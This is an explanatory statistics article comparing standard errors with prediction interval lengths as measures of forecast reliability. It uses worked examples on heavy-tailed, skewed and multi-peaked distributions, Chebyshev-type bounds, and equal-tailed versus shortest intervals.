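# Prediction interval length and standard error as measures of forecast reliability when distributions are not Gaussian

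## What a standard error and a prediction interval each report

A forecast of a number, such as tomorrow's temperature or the sale price of a house, usually comes with a measure of its reliability. Forecasters mostly use either a standard error or a prediction interval. A standard error is a typical size for the error of the forecast. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, say 90%. Its length can serve as a measure of reliability because a forecaster who knows less needs a longer range. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, calls these variance-based and interval-based measures.

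Under a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the symmetric bell curve, the length of a prediction interval is the standard error multiplied by a constant. Many quantities are distributed differently. A few outcomes may lie very far out, one side may stretch further than the other, or the outcomes may cluster around separate values. The two measures can then rank the reliability of forecasts differently, and some argue that interval length is the more robust measure.

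HouseCanary, a company that sells computer-generated valuations, gives the example of a house with a forecast standard deviation of 0.12, or 12% of its value, in its help page *When generating an automated valuation for a property, how are Confidence Scores*. If the estimate is $300,000, the standard error is $36,000 and the corresponding interval is $264,000 to $336,000. HouseCanary expects such a range to capture the later sale price about 68% of the time. The company also subtracts 0.12 from 1 to get a "confidence score" of 88%, which is not a probability, although it looks like one.

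In a normal distribution, 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. Whether 68% of houses also sell inside the range depends on the shape of the errors. The share is 58% if the errors follow a uniform distribution, spread evenly between two limits, and 76% if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal.

### Terms

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecaster assigns to the possible values of an outcome Y, given the known information x about the case (such as floor area, district and recent sales nearby). The conditional mean μ(x) is the average of Y under this distribution. The conditional variance σ²(x) is the expected squared distance of Y from μ(x). Its square root σ(x) is the predictive standard deviation, which has the same units as Y.

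The p-quantile Q(p) is the value that the outcome Y stays at or below with probability p, so Q(0.5) is the median. A prediction interval of level 1−α is a range meant to contain Y with probability 1−α, and its length is the upper end minus the lower end. The usual choice is the equal-tailed interval, from Q(α/2) to Q(1−α/2), which at the 90% level leaves 5% of the probability below and 5% above. *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled* (2020) gives this construction and treats the length as the degree of uncertainty. For a skewed distribution, some other ranges with the same probability are shorter.

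Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. It can differ from the level, which is why Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, call the level "nominal". Marginal coverage is the average over all inputs, while conditional coverage is the coverage at a given input. The two can differ widely. If a quarter of houses are unusual, intervals that contain the sale price for 97% of ordinary houses and 69% of unusual ones have 90% marginal coverage.

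A prediction interval also differs from a confidence interval, which concerns a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the average price in a district. Tian and colleagues trace the separate name to Proschan, who proposed it in 1953 because "confidence interval" generally referred to population parameters. Many forecasters still call a range for the next outcome a confidence interval.

### Three quantities called standard error

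The term "standard error" causes more confusion, because people use it for three quantities that can differ greatly in size. Nau (2014), in *Review of basic statistics and the simplest forecasting model*, distinguishes them with an example of 20 observations, assumed to be independent draws from one population. The sample mean is 96.35 and the sample standard deviation s is 28.96. The forecast for the next value is the sample mean.

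The error of that forecast has two sources. The next value differs from the population mean with variance σ², and the sample mean differs from it with variance σ²/n. The two deviations are independent, so their variances add to σ²(1 + 1/n). Replacing the unknown σ with s and taking the square root gives the standard error of the forecast, s√(1 + 1/n).

| Quantity | Formula | n = 20 | n = 2,000, same s |
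|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the mean | s/√n | 6.48 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation of the outcome | s | 28.96 | 28.96 |
| Standard error of the forecast | s√(1 + 1/n) | 29.68 | 28.97 |

More data shrink the uncertainty about the mean towards zero but do not change the scatter of individual outcomes. The forecast's standard error combines the two, and with 20 observations it is only 2.5% above the sample standard deviation, s.

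Regression has the same structure. Estima, which makes econometrics software, gives the standard error of a static forecast as s√(1 + x(X′X)⁻¹x′), where X holds the inputs of the past cases. The 1 represents the scatter around the regression line, and the other term represents the sampling error of the coefficients and grows as x moves away from the past cases. Neither formula accounts for the possibility that the model is wrong.

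A 95% range for Nau's next value would be too narrow if it were calculated from the standard error of the mean. It would run from 83 to 110 and contain only 6 of the 20 past observations. Gordon warned mortgage lenders in *Metrics Matter* (2005) that some vendors of automated valuations made much the same mistake. They reported the standard deviation of their coefficient estimates, which describes how well a model fitted, not how close its valuations would come to sale prices.

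From here on, an unqualified "standard error" means the predictive standard deviation σ(x), which describes the spread of the outcome itself. When the parameters are estimated from a small sample, σ(x) includes the uncertainty about them.

Small samples also affect the multiplier that turns a standard error into an interval. When σ is known, a 95% interval for a normal outcome extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. Nau estimates σ from 20 values, so the multiplier rises to 2.093, from Student's t distribution, and the interval runs from 34 to 158. Ignoring both corrections and reporting 96.35 ± 1.96 × 28.96 would give coverage of about 93%. Tian and colleagues call this the plug-in method, and its shortfall in coverage usually shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

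### When the two figures agree

For a normal predictive distribution, the equal-tailed (1−α) interval runs from μ(x) − zσ(x) to μ(x) + zσ(x), where z is the (1−α/2)-quantile of the standard normal distribution. Its length is 2zσ(x), or 1.35σ(x) at the 50% level, 3.29σ(x) at 90% and 3.92σ(x) at 95%. Dividing the length by 2z gives the standard deviation. Particle physicists and medical researchers often report a 68.3% or a 95% interval where other scientists would give one or two standard deviations. *Not Normal* (2016) points out that these practices are equivalent under normality. If one forecast has twice the standard deviation of another, its interval is twice as long at every level, so the ranking of the forecasts does not depend on the level.

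This result does not require normality. Suppose that Y = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε has mean 0, variance 1 and the same distribution for every x. These distributions form a location-scale family, in which x can shift and stretch the distribution but cannot change its shape. The p-quantile of Y is then μ(x) + σ(x)q(p), where q(p) is the p-quantile of ε, and the equal-tailed interval has length σ(x)[q(1−α/2) − q(α/2)]. Because the bracketed term does not depend on x, the standard error σ(x) and the interval length rank all forecasts the same way, even if the distribution is badly skewed or long-tailed, provided its variance is finite. A forecaster who wrongly assumes normality will therefore report the wrong lengths but still rank the forecasts correctly.

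Some methods produce intervals whose length is a fixed multiple of the estimated standard deviation. *Conditional predictive inference for high-dimensional stable algorithms* (Steinberger and Leeb, 2018) suggests dividing past errors by an estimate of the conditional standard deviation, taking quantiles of the results, and multiplying them by the estimated standard deviation of the new case. This improves coverage because the multiplier comes from data instead of a normal table, but ranking cases by interval length still gives the same order as ranking them by estimated standard deviation.

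So the standard error and the prediction interval length can rank forecasts differently only if the shape of the distribution changes with x. The table gives the lengths of equal-tailed intervals, in units of σ, for three shapes with the same standard deviation.

| Level | Uniform | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 3.12 | 3.29 | 3.26 |
| 99% | 3.43 | 5.15 | 6.51 |

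These forecasts are equally reliable by standard error. The Laplace forecast is the best of them by the 50% interval and by far the worst by the 99% interval, while the 90% intervals are all nearly the same length. Interval length is therefore a family of measures, one for each level, and the choice of level partly determines the ranking.

The standard deviation and the interval length can agree even when two distributions differ in shape. In *Defining Dispersion*, Eberl and Klar (2024) build on the dispersive order, which ranks one distribution as more spread out than another if every pair of its quantiles is at least as far apart as the corresponding pair in the other. When this order ranks two continuous distributions, every reasonable measure of spread, including the standard deviation and the interval length, must agree with the ranking. The order does not rank the uniform and Laplace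 columns, because the uniform has wider gaps between quantiles near the middle and the Laplace has wider gaps near the ends. For discrete outcomes such as small counts, Eberl and Klar find that the standard deviation is consistent with an order adapted to them, but the distance between two quantiles can violate it. Interval length is therefore a poor measure to rely on for forecasts of small whole numbers.

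Shape also matters when comparing two forecasting methods by interval length. A prediction's error is the method's estimation error plus noise that no method can remove. A noise density is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, as it is for all three shapes in the table. Steinberger and Leeb explain that with such noise, the method with the more dispersed estimation error also has the more dispersed prediction error, and so the longer interval. This can fail for other noise, and *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables* (2016) proves that interval length need not rise with mean squared prediction error.

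A method with larger estimation error can have a shorter prediction interval. For example, let the noise be −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 11%, 78% and 11%, and let the estimation error be normal. If the estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.01, the equal-tailed 80% prediction interval has length 1.97. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the length is 1.73. The interval shortens because the larger error spreads out the probability around −1 and 1, which moves the 10% and 90% quantiles inwards.

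### The argument for intervals

The case for interval length rests on four premises:

1. A reliability figure should tell its user where the outcome is likely to fall.
2. A standard deviation does so only for a user who already knows the shape of the predictive distribution.
3. An interval does so without that knowledge, and its length inherits the advantage.
4. Forecasters can estimate intervals without assuming a shape, and can check them against outcomes.

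The standard error can be useful to readers who don't need to know where the outcome will fall. Nau defends squared error partly because large errors often do disproportionate harm. If harm grows with the square of the error, the expected harm from forecasting the mean is proportional to the conditional variance, whatever the distribution's shape. Variances of independent quantities also add, which helps when forecasting a total. Nau prefers to report the forecast with its standard error and let readers calculate the intervals they want. This works if readers have the right multipliers, but Nau concedes that the calculations are unrealistic for extreme events when the errors are not normal.

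The dependence on shape is a standard principle in measurement science. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, notes that building an interval from a standard uncertainty requires information about the distribution, while an expanded uncertainty, which is half the length of an interval, requires no further information. A standard deviation alone still provides a bound, because Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 90% of any distribution with finite variance lies within 3.16 standard deviations of its mean. That range is nearly twice as long as the 90% range for a normal distribution, so it is safe but often too loose to be useful.

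Pernot adds that the reverse conversion, from an expanded uncertainty to a standard one, also cannot be done reliably without knowing the distribution. A 90% interval does not show how bad the remaining 10% of outcomes may be, and its length alone does not show where the interval lies.

*Relaxed Quantile Regression* (Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues, 2024) describes quantile regression, which fits the conditional quantiles directly, as a leading way to obtain intervals. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) corrects such intervals using errors on held-out data, so that their marginal coverage holds in finite samples for any distribution. Reliable intervals can require a lot of data. For forecasts made of an ensemble of simulated outcomes, Pernot considers them unattainable with fewer than several hundred members and recommends the standard deviation instead.

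A standard deviation can also be checked without assuming a distribution's shape, so checking is less one-sided than the fourth premise suggests. If each error is divided by its stated standard deviation, the squares of the results should average about 1. Problems arise when a standard deviation is checked as if it were an interval. Gordon told lenders to count how many sale prices fell within one standard deviation of the valuation and to expect at least 68%. If valuation errors followed a Laplace distribution, a vendor could understate the standard deviation by about 15% and still pass.

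The word "robust" in the claim covers two properties. According to *Predictive Interval Models for Non-parametric Regression* (2014), quantile regression is more robust to outliers than least squares and also makes fewer assumptions. Robustness to outliers means that a few extreme observations barely change the reported figure. Making fewer assumptions provides robustness to the distribution's shape, so "90%" means the same thing whether or not the distribution is normal.

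If the largest of Nau's 20 observations, 163, were mistyped as 1,630, the standard deviation would jump from 29 to 345. The range from the third smallest value to the third largest, which holds 80% of the sample, would still run from 61 to 126. A range that included the largest value would extend to 1,630, so the protection against outliers depends on the interval's level. This protection is useful here only because 1,630 is a mistake. If it were a real outcome, the standard deviation would reflect a danger that the 80% interval leaves out.

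## Heavy tails: when variance is infinite or set by rare outcomes

The variance weights each outcome by its squared distance from the mean, which is why one mistyped value could multiply the standard deviation of Nau's sample by twelve. In many forecasts, the extreme values are real possibilities rather than errors. The standard error then depends heavily on outcomes that almost never happen, so it is a poor guide to where the outcome will usually fall.

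### What the variance alone guarantees

Chebyshev's inequality limits how often an outcome can lie far from its mean, whatever the distribution, provided that the variance is finite:

P(|Y − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

To prove the bound, let Z = (Y − μ)/σ, so that Z² averages 1. Z²/k² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever |Z| is at least k. The probability that |Z| is at least k is therefore no more than the average of Z²/k², which is 1/k².

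Setting 1/k² to 5% gives k = 4.47, so the range within 4.47σ of the mean always holds at least 95% of the probability. No smaller multiplier works for every distribution. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, note that the bound is exact only if every outcome is either at the mean or kσ away from it. At the 95% level, that means a 95% chance of hitting the mean exactly and a 2.5% chance of landing 4.47σ away on each side.

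Few real forecasts resemble Chebyshev's worst case, and most have a single peak. For single-peaked distributions, the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality lowers the limit on the probability of an outcome more than k standard deviations from the mean to 4/(9k²), provided k is at least 1.63. A 95% range then needs only ±2.98σ. The worst case is still an odd distribution, with an 85% chance of the exact mean and the other 15% spread evenly over ±4.47σ. Gauss proved the same limit for distances from the peak in 1823, and Vysochanskij and Petunin extended it to distances from the mean in 1980.

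| Level | Any distribution | Any single-peaked distribution | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±3.16σ | ±2.11σ | ±1.64σ |
| 95% | ±4.47σ | ±2.98σ | ±1.96σ |
| 99% | ±10.00σ | ±6.67σ | ±2.58σ |

Even a forecaster who knows σ and is sure the distribution has a single peak needs a 95% range about 1.5 times as long as the normal distribution's, and a 99% range 2.6 times as long. At ±1σ, both inequalities allow up to 100% of outcomes to fall outside the range.

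A lender may worry only about a low sale price. The probability that the price falls more than kσ below the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²), and Ion and colleagues prove that if the distribution has a single peak, the limit is again 4/9 of that for k above 1.29. The price that a house has at most a 5% chance of falling below could then be as much as 4.36σ under the mean, or 2.81σ with a single peak, compared with 1.64σ under the normal distribution.

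### When the variance is infinite

These guarantees disappear if the variance is infinite, which can happen when a distribution has heavy tails. A tail is heavy if the probability of an outcome beyond y falls more slowly than any exponential curve as y grows. (Some writers use the term only for distributions with infinite variance.) Power laws are heavy tails in which this probability shrinks in proportion to y⁻ᵃ, where a is the tail exponent. Doubling y cuts the probability to a quarter if a = 2, but only to a half if a = 1.

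A power law with tail exponent a has a finite mean only if a exceeds 1 and a finite variance only if a exceeds 2 (Taleb, 2020, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*). Far out in the tail, the density is proportional to y⁻ᵃ⁻¹, so values near y contribute to the variance in proportion to y² × y⁻ᵃ⁻¹ = y¹⁻ᵃ. The sum of these contributions out to infinity is finite only if a exceeds 2.

Student's t distribution, which supplied the multiplier for Nau's small sample, has a centre m, a scale s and a tail exponent ν, also called the degrees of freedom. It approaches the normal distribution as ν grows. Its variance is s²ν/(ν − 2) when ν exceeds 2 and infinite otherwise. The standard deviation σ is 1.73s when ν = 3, 4.58s when ν = 2.1 and infinite when ν = 2, although the middle of the distribution hardly changes.

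With ν = 1 the t distribution is the Cauchy distribution, which does not even have a mean, but its quantiles are easy to calculate: Q(p) = m + s·tan(π(p − ½)). The equal-tailed interval has length 2s at the 50% level, 12.6s at 90%, 25.4s at 95% and 127s at 99%. Every distribution has finite quantiles for p strictly between 0 and 1, so its equal-tailed interval has a finite length at every level below 100%.

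Interval length can therefore compare forecasts that the standard error cannot. Suppose the forecasts for two houses both follow a Cauchy distribution, with scales of $10,000 and $20,000. Both standard errors are infinite, but the 90% intervals are $126,000 and $253,000 long, and the second forecast's interval is twice as long at every level. Taleb prefers to replace the standard deviation instead with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean. It is finite whenever the mean exists, so it works for tail exponents between 1 and 2 but not for the Cauchy, which has no mean.

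Infinite variance is hard to notice in practice because any finite sample has a finite standard deviation. In *A Simulation Study of the Robustness of Prediction Intervals*, Makarova (2012) simulated Cauchy data and calculated 95% prediction intervals from the sample standard deviation with the usual normal formula. Makarova scaled the data so that the middle half of the distribution was as wide as that of a standard normal. The intervals covered 90% of new outcomes with samples of 5 and 97% with samples of 200, so judged by coverage alone, the method seems to improve with more data.

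The correct 95% interval for these data has length 17. In the simulation, the median interval length rose from 10 with 5 observations to 47 with 200, and the mean length rose from 31 to 381. More data made the intervals worse because a larger sample is more likely to include a huge value. For Cauchy data, the sample standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the sample size instead of converging. Intervals built from a standard deviation have the same problem, so only intervals built from quantiles have an advantage here.

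Makarova also tried multipliers designed for Cauchy data. The multiplier had to fall from about 6.7 with 5 observations to about 0.9 with 200 to offset the growth of the standard deviation. When the data were normal, the multiplier for 200 observations gave only 62% coverage.

Real outcomes such as house prices have limits, so their variance is finite, but it depends on where the limit is. If a Cauchy distribution with s = 1 is cut off at ±1,000, its standard deviation is 25. If the cut-off is ±1,000,000, the standard deviation is 798. A forecaster who reports the standard deviation is therefore mostly reporting a guess about the largest possible outcome. The 90% interval has length 12.6 with either cut-off, to within 1%.

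### When the variance is finite but rare outcomes dominate it

A finite variance can be just as uninformative. Taleb gives the example of about a million values that all equal −1 except one, which equals 1,000,000. The mean absolute deviation is 2 and the standard deviation is 1,000, but an equal-tailed 99% interval for a randomly drawn value has length zero.

A less extreme case is a forecast that is normal with standard deviation 1 on 99% of occasions and normal with standard deviation 20 on the other 1%. The rare occasions raise the overall standard deviation from 1 to 2.23 but lengthen the 90% interval by only 2%, from 3.29 to 3.37. The 99% interval grows by a quarter, and the 99.9% interval becomes ten times as long. Comparing intervals at several levels shows where the distribution has widened, which the standard error alone does not.

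The next table gives the lengths of equal-tailed intervals for distributions that all have variance 1. The t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a scale of 0.577 to give it that variance. The Laplace distribution is borderline heavy-tailed because its tails are exponential.

| Level | Normal | Laplace | Student t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 3.29 | 3.26 | 2.72 |
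| 95% | 3.92 | 4.24 | 3.67 |
| 99% | 5.15 | 6.51 | 6.74 |

The t distribution has the heaviest tails of the three, but its 90% interval is 17% shorter than the normal distribution's, while its 99% interval is 31% longer. This happens because the variance is fixed at 1. If a few outcomes far from the mean contribute much of the variance, the others have to lie closer to the mean. The middle 90% of outcomes contribute 56% of the variance under the normal distribution and 29% under the t. The most extreme 1% contribute 8% under the normal and 36% under the t.

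Uncertainty about volatility has the same effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks an outcome is normally distributed but gives equal chances to two variances, one slightly above 1 and one slightly below, that average 1. Compared with a normal distribution with variance 1, the resulting density is higher within 0.74σ of the mean and beyond 2.33σ, and lower in the "shoulders" in between. *Four Points Beginner Risk Managers Should Learn from Jeff Holman's Mistakes* (2014) describes similar crossover points for a broad class of bell-shaped distributions.

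Therefore, no single multiplier converts σ into an interval for both distributions. At the 90% level, the correct multiplier is 1.64 for the normal and 1.36 for the t distribution, while at the 99% level it is 2.58 for the normal and 3.37 for the t. The ranking of two forecasts can also depend on the measure used. Compared with a normal forecast with a standard error of 1, a t forecast with a standard error of 1.1 has a shorter 90% interval (2.99 against 3.29) but a much longer 99% interval (7.42 against 5.15). The t forecast is preferable if the usual size of the error matters most, but the normal forecast is preferable if one must withstand the worst case in a hundred.

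### Why a 95% range can look correct

Even when tails are heavy, ±1.96σ often has coverage fairly close to 95%. For the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, an outcome falls within kσ of the mean with probability (2/π)[arctan k + k/(1 + k²)], with the angle in radians. This formula gives the coverage figures below.

| Range | Normal | Laplace | Student t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1σ | 68.3% | 75.7% | 81.8% |
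| ±1.96σ | 95.0% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| ±3σ | 99.73% | 98.56% | 98.62% |
| ±5σ | 99.99994% | 99.92% | 99.68% |

The ±1.96σ range covers close to 95% of outcomes under the t distribution only because it happens to end near ±2.1σ, which is about where the t and normal distributions have equal coverage. Narrower ranges cover more under the t distribution than under the normal, and wider ranges cover less. A ±3σ range misses 1.4% of outcomes under the t distribution, about five times as many as under the normal.

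The coincidence holds fairly generally. With 4 degrees of freedom, ±1.96σ covers 95.0% of outcomes, and with 5 it covers 94.7%. It fails as the variance approaches infinity. With 2.1 degrees of freedom, ±1.96σ covers 99% and even ±1σ covers 96%, because σ is so large compared with the width of the middle of the distribution.

A forecaster who checks only the 95% level could easily conclude that the errors are normal, and then understate how often outcomes fall within ±1σ and greatly understate the risk of a large error. An outcome more than 5σ from the mean occurs about once in 1.7 million forecasts under the normal distribution, but about once in 309 under the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

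### Which uses of the standard error survive

When tails are heavy, the normal probabilities attached to a given number of standard errors can be wrong by a large factor away from the 95% level. For the same reason, counting standard deviations is an unreliable way to judge how surprising an outcome is. *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails* (2018) reports that many data sets contain values more than 5 or even 10 standard deviations from the average. Such values are good evidence against normality, but when the variance is infinite, distance cannot be measured in standard deviations at all. The standard error is also unreliable for ranking forecasts whose tails differ.

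A forecaster can calculate an expected squared error and add the variances of independent outcomes whenever the variances are finite. The Chebyshev and Vysochanskij–Petunin inequalities also still hold. A forecaster who needs one of these properties has no reason to abandon σ, although the variance of a heavy-tailed distribution is hard to estimate from a small sample.

An estimated standard deviation, σ̂(x), can also remain useful as a relative scale, even if the normal multipliers can't be trusted. Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, describe a common version of the scaled-error method that Steinberger and Leeb suggest. This version ignores the signs of the errors, so the interval is the forecast plus or minus q·σ̂(x), where q is a multiplier learned from held-out cases. If the scaled errors followed the t distribution in the table,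 q would be about 1.36 at the 90% level and 3.37 at the 99% level.

This works even if the true variance is infinite, because σ̂(x) only has to separate the more variable cases from the less variable ones. Any error in its overall size cancels when the forecaster multiplies by q. But because the method uses the same q for every case, if some cases have heavier tails than others, the intervals will be too short for some and too long for others, even when the average coverage is right. Cuonzo and Deliu add that such intervals are always symmetric around the forecast, so they can miss too often on one side.

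### Predicting the weight of the tails

Another approach lets the weight of the tails vary from case to case. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, trained neural networks that predict the centre m, scale s and degrees of freedom ν of a t distribution for each input. The prediction interval runs from m − ts to m + ts, where t is the multiplier for the predicted ν. The design requires ν to exceed 1 but allows it to be 2 or less, in which case the predicted variance is infinite but the interval is still finite.

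The main comparison was with networks that predict the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Both the normal and the t networks learn by maximising the probability they assign to the training data. In the normal network, the penalty for an error grows with the square of the error, so an error of 10 standard deviations adds 50. The network can reduce this penalty by predicting a larger variance, which lengthens its intervals. In a t network with ν = 3, an error of 10 scale units adds only about 7, so the network gains much less by widening its distribution.

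Pourkamali-Anaraki first tested this on artificial data with extra noise in 10% of the training cases. The target was 90% coverage. The normal and t networks each covered 95% of the 100 test cases, but the t intervals were 18% shorter on average (5.20 versus 6.36). A third method, which trained separate networks to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles, gave shorter intervals than either and still met the 90% target.

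The largest test used records of 10,000 students to predict a performance score between 10 and 100, again with a target coverage of 90%. The table shows average coverage and interval length for four of the nine network sizes.

| Hidden layers and units per layer | Normal | Student t | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 32 units | 93.9%, length 185.3 | 89.8%, length 6.7 | 89.6%, length 7.7 |
| 2 layers, 32 units | 96.1%, length 94.8 | 89.6%, length 6.7 | 89.2%, length 6.7 |
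| 3 layers, 8 units | 97.7%, length 119.8 | 95.7%, length 11.0 | 90.0%, length 6.8 |
| 3 layers, 32 units | 89.6%, length 9.0 | 92.7%, length 7.0 | 90.0%, length 7.5 |

The t networks gave the shortest intervals, or tied for the shortest, at seven of the nine network sizes. But the enormous gap between their intervals and those of the normal networks is weak evidence about heavy tails. Scores between 10 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 45, so a normal forecast that ignored the inputs and used the correct overall variance would have a 90% interval no longer than 148. The normal networks exceeded that length at four of the nine sizes, which suggests that their training went wrong. The normal network with 3 layers of 32 units gave intervals that averaged only 9.0. Pourkamali-Anaraki deliberately did little tuning, so the experiment partly measured how easily each type of network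 trains.

The quantile networks are a fairer comparison, and their results differed little from those of the t networks. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, the t networks had median coverage of 88% to 90% and median lengths of 5.9 to 8.2, depending on network size. The quantile networks had slightly shorter intervals, at 5.6 to 7.4, but their coverage fell as low as 85%. On data about the strength of concrete, no method, including the t networks, consistently reached 90% coverage.

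## Skewed and multi-peaked outcomes: which interval to report

The normal, Laplace and t distributions are symmetric with a single peak. An equal-tailed interval for any of them is centred on the mean, and no other interval with the same probability is shorter. Prices, waiting times and rainfall rarely have distributions of this shape. If a distribution is skewed or has several peaks, a forecaster can choose between quite different 90% intervals, and this choice can matter as much as whether to report an interval or a standard error.

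### Skewed outcomes

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. It is always positive and has a long tail of high values, so analysts often use the lognormal distribution for prices and incomes. If the logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the quantity has a median of 1, a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 2.16.

The usual 95% range, the mean ±1.96σ, runs from −2.59 to 5.88. About 30% of its length lies below zero, where no outcome can fall, so all the outcomes it misses are above its upper limit. The range still covers 96% of outcomes, so checking coverage alone would not reveal this problem. The equal-tailed 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 7.10, with 2.5% of outcomes on each side. It is shorter than the ±1.96σ range (6.96 against 8.47), even though its upper limit is higher.

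The symmetric range is misplaced because the variance combines squared distances on both sides of the mean into one number. In this example, the 31% of outcomes above the mean contribute 85% of the variance. The range still extends equally far in both directions, although all outcomes below the mean are within 1.65 of it.

Total coverage does not reveal this problem, even across a wide range of skewness. The table shows what happens to the ±1.96σ range as the standard deviation of the logarithm changes.

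| Standard deviation of the logarithm | Mean ±1.96σ | Outcomes below | Outcomes above | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.52 to 1.55 | 0.4% | 4.1% | 95.5% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 to 2.32 | 0% | 4.6% | 95.4% |
| 1 | −2.59 to 5.88 | 0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| 2 | −98.6 to 113.4 | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

Even in the mildest case, misses are about ten times as common above the range as below it. As with heavy tails, the normal range looks better than it is when judged only at the 95% level. When the logarithm of the outcome has standard deviation 1, the normal 99% range ends at 7.22 and leaves 2.4% of outcomes above it, rather than the intended 0.5%.

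A forecaster who knows that the outcome is lognormal can avoid these problems by calculating the standard error of the logarithm. The 95% range for the logarithm is −1.96 to 1.96, and exponentiating its ends gives 0.14 to 7.10, which is exactly the equal-tailed interval. So the standard error works for a skewed outcome if the forecaster can find a scale on which the outcome is roughly normal, but the equal-tailed interval does not require such a scale.

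Like the standard error, interval length alone doesn't show the direction of the skew. Suppose two houses each have a mean forecast price of $300,000. The first forecast is the lognormal distribution above, shifted and stretched so that one unit is worth $20,000, and the second is its mirror image.

| | Standard error | 95% length | 95% interval | Chance of a price below $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
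| First house | $43,200 | $139,000 | $270,000 to $409,000 | 0% |
| Second house | $43,200 | $139,000 | $191,000 to $330,000 | 7.7% |

A lender who has lent $250,000 against each of two houses cannot tell the safe loan from the risky one by interval length or standard error alone. A forecaster should therefore report both ends of the interval, even if a program uses only its length to sort cases.

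### The shortest interval

An equal-tailed 90% interval leaves 5% probability in each tail, but a 90% interval could also run from the 1% quantile to the 91% quantile, or from the 8% quantile to the 98% quantile. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) defines the shortest interval as the one that minimises the length b − a among all intervals [a, b] with probability at least 1−α.

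For a smooth distribution with a single peak, the density is the same at both ends of the shortest interval, unless the interval has reached the edge of the possible values. If the density were higher at the upper end, the forecaster could move the interval up slightly, gain more probability than was lost, and then trim the surplus to get a shorter interval.

That exception applies to the exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, whose density is highest at zero and falls steadily. If the mean wait is 1 hour, the equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00 hours, and the shortest runs from 0 to 2.30 hours. The equal-tailed interval excludes waits of under three minutes, where the density is highest, and includes waits of between 2.3 and 3 hours, where it is much lower.

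| Level | Equal-tailed interval | Shortest interval | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 to 1.39 | 0 to 0.69 | 37% |
| 90% | 0.05 to 3.00 | 0 to 2.30 | 22% |
| 99% | 0.01 to 5.30 | 0 to 4.61 | 13% |

The difference is largest at low coverage levels. *Nonlinear Modal Interval Regression for Bivariate Data Analysis* (Yao, Araki and Iwata, 2026) shows the same effect in ten years of daily rainfall in Sendai, Japan, counting only days with at least 0.1 mm. The interquartile range and the shortest 50% interval each contain half of these days, but the shortest interval is much narrower. It describes an ordinary wet day better, but leaves out the heavy days that someone designing drains needs to know about.

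A common argument for the shortest interval is that, of two intervals with the same correct coverage, the shorter is more informative. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) call this the common prescription for choosing between correctly calibrated intervals, and give a rationale for it, in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*. But two forecasters using the same exponential distribution could report intervals with equal coverage that are 2.94 and 2.30 hours long, and the second forecaster would seem more certain despite having the same information.

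Lengths can therefore be compared fairly only between intervals of the same type, and even then the choice of type can change which forecast ranks as more reliable. A normal forecast with a standard deviation of 0.8 has a 90% interval of length 2.63, whether the interval is equal-tailed or shortest. That is shorter than the exponential forecast's equal-tailed interval but longer than its shortest interval.

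Readers can also underestimate the chance of an outcome above a shortest interval. Because most published intervals are equal-tailed, someone told that the 90% interval for a wait ends at 2.30 hours might assume a 5% chance of waiting longer, when the true chance is 10%. For the lognormal distribution, the shortest 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 5.19, and almost all of the remaining 5% is above it.

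A distribution can have more than one shortest interval. In Brehmer and Gneiting's example of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, every interval of length 0.9 within those limits is a shortest 90% interval. Equal-tailed intervals may not be unique either when the outcome is a count. Brehmer and Gneiting consider an outcome that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all satisfy the definition of an equal-tailed 80% interval. Their lengths range from 1 to 3 and their coverage from 80% to 100%, which is another reason to avoid using interval length when outcomes are small whole numbers.

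### Changing the scale

Forecasters often change scale, for example from prices to logarithms of prices. An increasing transformation keeps outcomes in the same order, so it turns the 5% quantile on one scale into the 5% quantile on the other. Forecasters can therefore convert an equal-tailed interval by transforming its ends. A decreasing transformation, such as from journey time to average speed, swaps the ends, but the interval still leaves the same probability on each side.

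The shortest interval lacks this property. For the lognormal quantity above, the shortest 95% interval is 0.03 to 5.19. On the logarithmic scale, the shortest is −1.96 to 1.96, which converts back to 0.14 to 7.10. Two forecasters with identical beliefs would publish different shortest intervals if one worked in dollars and the other in logarithms. The intervals differ because stretching part of the scale spreads its probability more thinly, which changes where the density is highest.

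Brehmer and Gneiting count this as one argument for equal-tailed intervals. Another is their proof that, for many practically relevant classes of distributions, no scoring function can reward honest reports of the shortest interval.

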